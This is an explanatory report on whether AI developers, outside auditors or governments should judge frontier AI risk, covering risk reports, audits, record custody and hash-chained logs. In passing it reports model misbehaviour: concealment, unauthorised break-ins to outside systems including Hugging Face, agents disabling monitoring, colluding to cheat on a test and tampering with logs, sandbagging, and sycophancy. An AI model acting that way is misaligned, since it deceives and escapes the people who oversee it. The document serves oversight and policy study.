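# Who should judge AI risk: developers' own checks, outside auditors or governments

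## What has to be judged, and who could judge it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the group changes as the technology advances. Judging AI risk means finding out how much harm such systems could do, whether the developer's precautions work, and whether the remaining danger is acceptable. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, developers still did much of this testing themselves in November 2026, although some were also calling for independent assessment.

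Most people use these models as chatbots, coding assistants or parts of other firms' software, but developers also use them in house, where outsiders cannot observe them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported heavy internal use of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, for coding, generating data and other "agentic" work, meaning multi-step jobs that a model carries out with little supervision. By August the company had a model it called "Model 2", apparently stronger than anything it sold, and had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outside testers cannot get access to such a model by buying a subscription, yet a fault in it could do lasting damage. Anthropic warned investors in an October 2026 stock-market filing that a misbehaving model could undermine its safety research or introduce vulnerabilities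 into the training of later models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

### One claim, taken apart

A company in this position will try to reassure people with risk claims, which are statements about what its models have done or might do. One claim simple enough to follow through every stage of judging is "our models have not tried to work against us during internal use."

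Each part of that sentence needs defining before anyone can test it. "Our models" might include early versions that never became products, and "internal use" might include training runs and safety tests. The hardest phrase to define is "tried to work against us". In an April 2026 assessment of its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had seen a willingness to take improper actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, active concealment. A strict reader would call this behavior working against the company. Anthropic judged that the tendency did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

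Such a claim can also be true yet omit what the public most wants to know. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems on four occasions during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, so a company lawyer could still maintain that no model had worked against its developer. But in the stock-market filing, IBTimes UK reported, Anthropic said that models including its own had been involved in attempts to manipulate or subvert the mechanisms that grade and oversee them. After that disclosure, Anthropic could hardly make the example claim without qualification.

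Developers therefore publish more guarded statements, in several kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger; OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report is the developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why it accepts that danger.

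Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its chapter on misalignment (behaviour or goals that differ from what a model's makers intended) rests on eight main claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without the company knowing, and that the company has considered the right threats. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a reviewer rejects one of the eight claims, the overall rating may no longer follow.

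Risk ratings can differ by a single word. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose summary had rated alignment risk "low" where the body said "very low". Two months later, Axios reported, the company raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers outside the company had little way to tell whether "low" was the right rating either time.

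### From a record to a decision

Checking the example claim takes six steps, and a failure early on spoils everything after it.

Somebody has to record what the models did. Model records are the saved versions, training data, test transcripts, monitoring alerts, incident files and decision papers that a developer keeps about a model. Logs matter most for a claim about internal use. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed automated monitoring of internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool, along with checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring. The company conceded in its October filing that monitoring does not reach every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Unlogged sessions can't support a claim about internal use, even if monitoring has raised few alerts.

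Whoever judges the risk also has to see the records. The developer normally has custody of them, meaning that it physically holds them and can decide who else sees them, so an outsider without legal powers has to negotiate access. The terms vary a good deal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive other non-public data.

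The next step is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. To probe the example claim, a tester might give a model a staged office job and watch whether it sabotages the work. That shows how the model behaves in a staged setting. Learning what it did in real sessions also requires searching the logs, and searches miss things. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth was in a batch of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Preparing material to share with METR, an outside group, led staff to that batch in August. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and no further case of similar severity turned up. Anthropic did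 all of this searching itself, using its own model to review the transcripts.

Somebody still has to interpret the results. On the August report's section about models that automate AI research, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a disagreement is about judgement as much as data, and it matters because a safety framework ties a developer's precautions to the level of danger it believes it has reached.

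Control over publication is a separate power. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or removed information from it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but the same terms would have let Anthropic keep a damning review unpublished.

Finally, someone has to act on the judgment. After the break-ins, Anthropic suspended certain evaluations and some of its riskier training environments. In June 2026 the US government issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Private outsiders have no such power, but they can influence people who control money. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses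 that build on audited models.

An audit combines several of these steps. The auditor is an outsider who verifies a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. Probing a public chatbot from home counts as an evaluation but not an audit. Audits differ in depth, and Brundage and colleagues grade them on four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

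Developers, private outsiders and governments can each take any of the six steps, though with different tools.

| Step | Developer | Private outsider | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Logs internal use; files alerts and incidents | Keeps transcripts of its own tests | Keeps transcripts of its own tests; can require incident reports |
| See | Holds the records already | Negotiates access by contract | Negotiates access, or compels it where a law allows |
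| Test | Tests throughout training and use | Tests models and searches whatever logs it receives | Tests models, sometimes with classified knowledge of threats |
| Conclude | Writes a risk report | Writes a review or an audit opinion | Makes an official finding |
| Publish | Releases a system card or risk report | Releases its findings, within the contract | Releases findings or keeps them secret |
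| Act | Fixes, delays or withdraws a model | Withholds approval; warns customers, insurers or officials | Orders a suspension or sets conditions |

One arrangement can draw on several columns, as existing ones do, so the choice is not simply between self-regulation and state control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) kept custody of their records but let METR test their most capable internal models. METR drew the conclusions, and the companies decided which of their non-public facts it could print but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust. Because this finding is about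 what could happen, a company could accept it and still maintain that its models had never tried.

### Three arrangements and their advocates

One argument for letting developers judge their own models is that they know them best. They know what went into training, hold the logs, and can change the model the day they find a fault. Business Standard notes that in-house evaluation lets a company catch weaknesses during training, before the product is released. An outsider who arrives shortly before release has a few weeks to learn what the staff have known for months.

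The Trump administration is the main political advocate of this view, though its version adds voluntary outside audits. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" when six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). An executive order that Trump signed in June explicitly states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance (PPC Land, 2026). The directive against Anthropic followed that same month, so the administration has not trusted self-policing in every case.

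Brundage and colleagues make two points against developers judging their own systems. Developers cannot foresee every way their systems might cause harm, and close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. Developers also want to ship, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where the manufacturer did too much of the certification itself. These problems can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. The developer would like the example claim to be true, and the people checking it work for the developer.

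A private assessor has less reason than a developer to be lenient, since it earns nothing from a model's release. It can also work with several developers and compare them. Brundage and colleagues want audits that are "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", as in financial auditing. Private firms would do the work, while governments would set minimum standards of competence and independence and punish negligent auditors. The authors doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with new models, and they would rather not concentrate oversight in one institution. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the answer, though they signed as individuals and not all of them endorse every claim.

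Less reason to be lenient is not the same as none. METR has been candid that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also let any company withdraw silently from the pilot before approving the use of its information. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, sees a further danger in seating auditors among a developer's staff, which she calls "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

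Governments, unlike private assessors, can demand records from an unwilling developer and stop a model over its developer's objections. They also answer to courts and voters. Proposals built on those powers range from inspection to approval. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework with federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release. Developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senate negotiators had earlier drafted a power to block unsafe models, Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Some proposals go as far as a government body that would assess and approve systems before release, according to the Center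 for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

In the United States, much of this had yet to happen by late 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes federal testers examining models before release, but under agreements with the developers. Government power over AI models does not guarantee public accountability either. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models. The June directive to Anthropic contained no specific details of the national security concern behind it, and the company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block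 a model in extraordinary situations, but that this decision did not meet the standard of a clear, rules-based process.

Anthropic similarly wants the government to have a blocking power, but under a transparent statutory process. Under a draft bill it has pitched to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would test their models and disclose the findings. Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess both the models and the company, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists. The department could then request a halt, which only a federal judge could order.

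## How developers check their own models

Even under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would run the first tests and write up the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their internal checks for an outsider to follow a model through them, from the danger thresholds to the system card. Both companies have written rules for these checks, but their staff still make judgement calls at almost every stage, and those calls often decide the outcome.

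### From threshold to system card

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has decided it needs stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though how much is sufficient remains a matter of judgement. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to sell it.

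Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. The third covers models with so much access and responsibility that a misaligned one could commit sabotage and raise the odds of a later catastrophe. The fourth covers models that automate research, above all AI research.

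Anthropic has defined the research threshold most exactly. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because progress compounds, doubling its pace squares the yearly gain. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, the gain is ninefold. At double the pace, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

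Someone still has to apply such a definition. Anthropic writes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company reported in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its production systems and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Estimating that speedup depends on how fast the research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

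Developers start testing before a model is finished. The checks in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview include reviews of the training environments and data, and red-teaming of the training monitors, in which people deliberately tried to get bad behaviour past them. Developers then run the same tests on successive models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights one that measures how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%.

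OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how testing can change a release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It ran more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, according to its *Path to Astra*, and released the model on 3 September.

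The result of a test also depends on how hard the testers try. A model may look harmless because nobody gave it good tools, enough attempts or useful instructions. In a review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late, and responded by extending the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Both decisions may have been sensible, but the company was judging its own lapses.

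Developers also invite outsiders to red-team finished models. One Anthropic system card covers external red-teaming and a live bug bounty, in which the company pays people who find weaknesses. Anthropic wants its own red team to eventually find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. This ambitious target suggests that the company does not assume its staff are better at finding weaknesses than outsiders.

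Developers then have to interpret the results, some of which fall in the range they have marked as dangerous. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored in that range on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because models had come close to the test's maximum score and the targets were simulated people. Those criticisms are fair, but they would have applied equally to a reassuring score, and a company has less reason to look for flaws in a test that its model has passed.

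Models can also distort the results. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has warned that a model might "sandbag", or temporarily perform worse in a dangerous-capability test, to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

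Once staff start using a model, monitoring supplements the tests. Anthropic searches logs, checks code changes and reviews models before internal deployment. It can also stop actions using sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and classifiers, which are automatic filters that block what they identify as dangerous. The company says it aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI systems to search the logs. It had not reached that state when it published the July policy. Monitoring may get harder as models improve. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's system card for Astra documented a measurable decline in how well monitors could follow the model's written reasoning.

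Anthropic compiles the evidence into a risk report every three to six months. Specialists draft it, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

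OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, does the equivalent review. The group can recommend a release, ask for stronger protections or advise delay. But the company's leadership makes the final decision, AI News reported when the framework came out in 2025.

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling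 Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what a good argument is. Anthropic partly agrees, and its policy describes judgement by third parties as probably the best way to apply the industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic may redact its published risk reports to obey the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. Some material stays private altogether. Anthropic wrote an internal review of its February report and gave it to METR, whose *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists it as non-public evidence.

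Developers can also revise a system card later, as Anthropic did in June. OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's card on 22 September, almost three weeks after release, saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and put the new results in an appendix. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

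### What insiders can do

The strongest practical argument for internal checks is that developers can act quickly. OpenAI could act on its first worrying results from Astra while the model was still in development and no customer had it. When Anthropic learned in 2026 that contractors had used stolen access to reach Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, it cut off that access within ninety minutes, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. But the access had been open for weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

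Before publishing its August risk report, Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the chapter on misalignment, with access to much of the company's internal messaging, confidential documents and source code. Clubic reports that this took 24 minutes. Its review described the chapter as honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the evidence justified. Few outsiders could get that much access so quickly. However, the model was hardly an independent reviewer, since Anthropic had trained it and the chapter partly concerned its own behaviour.

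Employees may be a better check. Anthropic promises to give the unredacted report to at least 200 of them, to accept anonymous complaints that it has broken its policy, and not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These employees know the systems and might notice if the published account differed from the private one.

Testers inside the company can also record information that is too dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. But most of these advantages come from access, which a developer could grant to a trusted outsider. The only exception is the developer's ability to change the model immediately.

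### Conflict of interest and blind spots

OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), illustrates both of Brundage and colleagues' objections (commercial pressure and blind spots).

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Before the launch, the company had run its standard automated tests, and the results looked good. It had also given the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off.

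OpenAI launched anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its deployment tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had discussed the risk. The company thought the fault came partly from training, where it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' approval also helped the faulty model pass the review.

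User approval is reasonable to measure, but it is also what a company selling a chatbot wants. An outside auditor who only checked that OpenAI had completed its normal tests would probably have passed the update. OpenAI's own testers came closest to catching the problem, but the company had no rule that gave their doubts enough weight. It later committed to blocking launches on such qualitative evidence even when the numbers looked good.

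California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns much more serious failures, though the state has not yet proved any of them. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet tested them without adequate containment or oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks, broke its own policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

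According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding detailed information about the full set of incidents. It wants a court to order changes, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation.

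OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit against the company appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

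The company has a point about the rest of the industry. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, and thezvi notes that Anthropic noticed only after the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old transcripts. This makes it harder to blame OpenAI's culture alone, but it strengthens the objection about blind spots, because two developers with large safety teams each missed intrusions by their own models. In both companies, the models were running without some of their normal safeguards. Removing safeguards is useful because it lets testers learn what a model can do at full strength, but it also means that an internal check can cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent.

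A court may eventually establish whether commercial pressure contributed to OpenAI's failures. Official investigators have already answered a similar question about the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying the plane on its behalf.

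The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report of September 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA, though four Boeing employees authorised to represent the agency knew of it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

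The Boeing case is good evidence that commercial pressure can keep a known danger from the people who need to hear about it, even when the checkers have a formal duty to the public. Frontier AI developers have more discretion than Boeing had. Boeing needed a regulator's approval and had to meet detailed standards, such as the requirement that a catastrophic failure be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers largely write their own thresholds, and nobody has a comparable figure for sabotage by an AI model. The crashes don't show that giving officials the final word would be enough, since the committee also documented cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

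### When developers report their own failures

AI developers have published some of their worst results, whereas Boeing kept its worst simulator result from the regulator. Publishing them is the best reply to the charge that developers cannot judge themselves honestly. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra the morning after reaching them, a month before it had a product to sell. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta then used that finding against the company.

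Anthropic admitted several safety lapses in its August risk report. The company had left its bioweapon filters off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The roughly 50,000 contractors were rating Claude models' answers, and many had passed only weak background checks. thezvi lists other disclosures from the report, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents use sensitive resources.

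Mowshowitz had doubted that the risk reports would be worth much, but he changed his mind. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those reported, but he didn't expect Anthropic to reveal them all. His approval depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst ones, which a reader of the published report cannot check.

Some of the disclosures were also less spontaneous than they seem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three break-ins that the company reported on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic has since promised to publish what it learns about its models' behaviour through a regular process, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. That should make it easier to interpret cases where Anthropic reports nothing, though by its own description the company runs the process itself.

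The filter failure shows how much such honesty depends on the records a company has kept. According to Clubic, a technical setting meant for internal use had stopped the filter from blocking dangerous exchanges and logging alerts for eleven months. Anthropic still had the conversations and ran them all through Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly malicious use, though a handful of exchanges could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that undiscovered problems of the same kind were now more likely, and raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible.

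## Who keeps the records, and how an outsider can trust them

If Anthropic had deleted its contractors' conversations after a month, its staff would have had to guess what got through during the other ten months the filter was inactive, and no outsider could have corrected the guess.

Seven kinds of record bear on how dangerous a model is.

| Record | Questions it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Saved model versions | Is this the model that the developer tested? Does it behave the same way if someone repeats the test? |
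| Training data and settings | What might have taught the model to behave like this? Had it already seen the test questions? |
| Test transcripts | What did the model do, and does the published score reflect it? |
| Monitoring alerts | What did the developer's filters catch in real use, and how did staff respond? |
| Incident files | What went wrong, when did staff find out, and what did they change? |
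| Computing use | Did the developer run anything that its other records leave out? |
| Decision papers | What did the people who approved a release know at the time, and who disagreed? |

A serious investigation needs several of these at once. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR listed what independent researchers would have to do to find the root cause: run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for signs of similar incidents during training. METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how it influenced the behaviour. A developer that had thrown away its training data or early model versions couldn't offer all of this access, even if it wanted to.

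How deep an audit can go depends on the same records. At the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor relies on the company's written statements about training. At the second, the auditor also sees samples of training and test logs, figures for computing use and the documents behind decisions. The third requires detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of where they came from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon.

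### Four forms of custody

At present the developer usually keeps the records and hands over what an outsider asks for. The Hugging Face investigation worked this way. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI collected data at the investigators' request and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI also wrote its own account of the incident, but the investigation's scope did not include checking it.

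OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board that week to help each other cheat on a test. The week's transcripts can't show whether something similar happened in June. A developer with something to hide could exploit such limits or hand over only the harmless part of a file, but an honest developer might also hand over a partial file because the rest was deleted in a routine clear-out.

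Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would discourage refusals, but an auditor can only ask for a record if it has reason to think the record exists.

Assessors can instead keep their own copies, along with working papers that record what they tested, what evidence they relied on and how they reached their conclusions. Financial auditors already do this, so an inspector can check years later whether they did the work, if the papers survive. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, shredded Enron documents in 2001 as Enron collapsed. US rules now require auditors of public companies to keep such papers for seven years.

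AI assessors are under pressure to destroy the data they collect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes data-destruction clauses among its protections against theft. Yet Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for someone else to repeat it. An assessor could satisfy both by destroying its copies of sensitive transcripts and keeping its notes, as long as the developer had to preserve the originals and the assessor could recognise them later.

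Governments mostly hold filings, such as incident reports and risk assessments that a law requires. Officials can read them, and a court may be able to order their release. A developer can be penalized for a false filing, so filings are more trustworthy than blog posts. But the developer still writes them, and may leave out the same things it would leave out anywhere else. Thieves also target government archives. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and stole companies' unpublished earnings reports, which traders used to make more than $4 million.

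Officials can also misuse the records they hold. They could leak a developer's incident files during a dispute with it. An archive of users' conversations would be more dangerous, because a security service could search it for reasons unrelated to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies how states might check each other's AI development, warns that verification without restraint could centralise information and power.

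A neutral party, such as an escrow firm, could hold copies of the records that it can't read. The developer would encrypt the files and deposit them, and someone else, perhaps a court, would hold the key. Software buyers use a similar arrangement to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. The deposited copy would survive if the developer deleted its own. However, the escrow firm couldn't tell whether it had received test transcripts or blank pages until somebody decrypted the files. Anyone who stole both the copy and the key could read all the records.

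The neutral party could instead hold only digital fingerprints of the records. These contain almost nothing worth stealing, but they can't replace a record the developer has destroyed.

Aircraft flight recorders combine some of these features. Airlines carry them, regulations specify what they must record, and investigators take them after a crash. Even so, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the event. AI developers have no standard recorder. They choose what to log, and their models may be able to access the logs. Greenblatt reports that in the July incident, agents trying to cheat on the test also tried to tamper with logs. A record can therefore be false before any outsider can copy it.

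### What a digital fingerprint proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as the file's digital fingerprint. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on any computer, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and the number of possible hashes, which has 78 digits, is too large for trial and error to work.

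Suppose a developer tests whether a model will sabotage its work, producing 10,000 transcripts. On 2 March it puts them into one file and gives the file's 64-character hash to an auditor, who learns nothing about the tests from it. In June the developer hands over the file, and the auditor computes the hash again and compares it with the one from March. If they match, the file is the one that existed in March. Softening one sentence in one transcript, or removing the worst fifty transcripts, would produce a different hash.

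If the developer ran 10,200 tests and deleted the 200 in which the model behaved worst before computing the hash, the strings would still match in June, because the file hasn't changed since March. They would also match if someone had invented half the transcripts in February. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says the guarantee is only that the file existed in a particular form by a particular date and that nobody has changed it since without detection.

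A developer can narrow this gap by lodging fingerprints continuously. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, calculates each entry's fingerprint, or hash, from the entry and the previous hash. Nobody can remove or rewrite an old entry without changing every later hash. An outside service adds a dated stamp at intervals, which stops the operator from quietly rebuilding the whole chain. The developer could also lodge its test plan in advance. If the auditor had received a plan for 10,200 tests in February, it would have noticed that 200 were missing. But real use doesn't follow a plan, and the chain shows no gap if a session was never logged.

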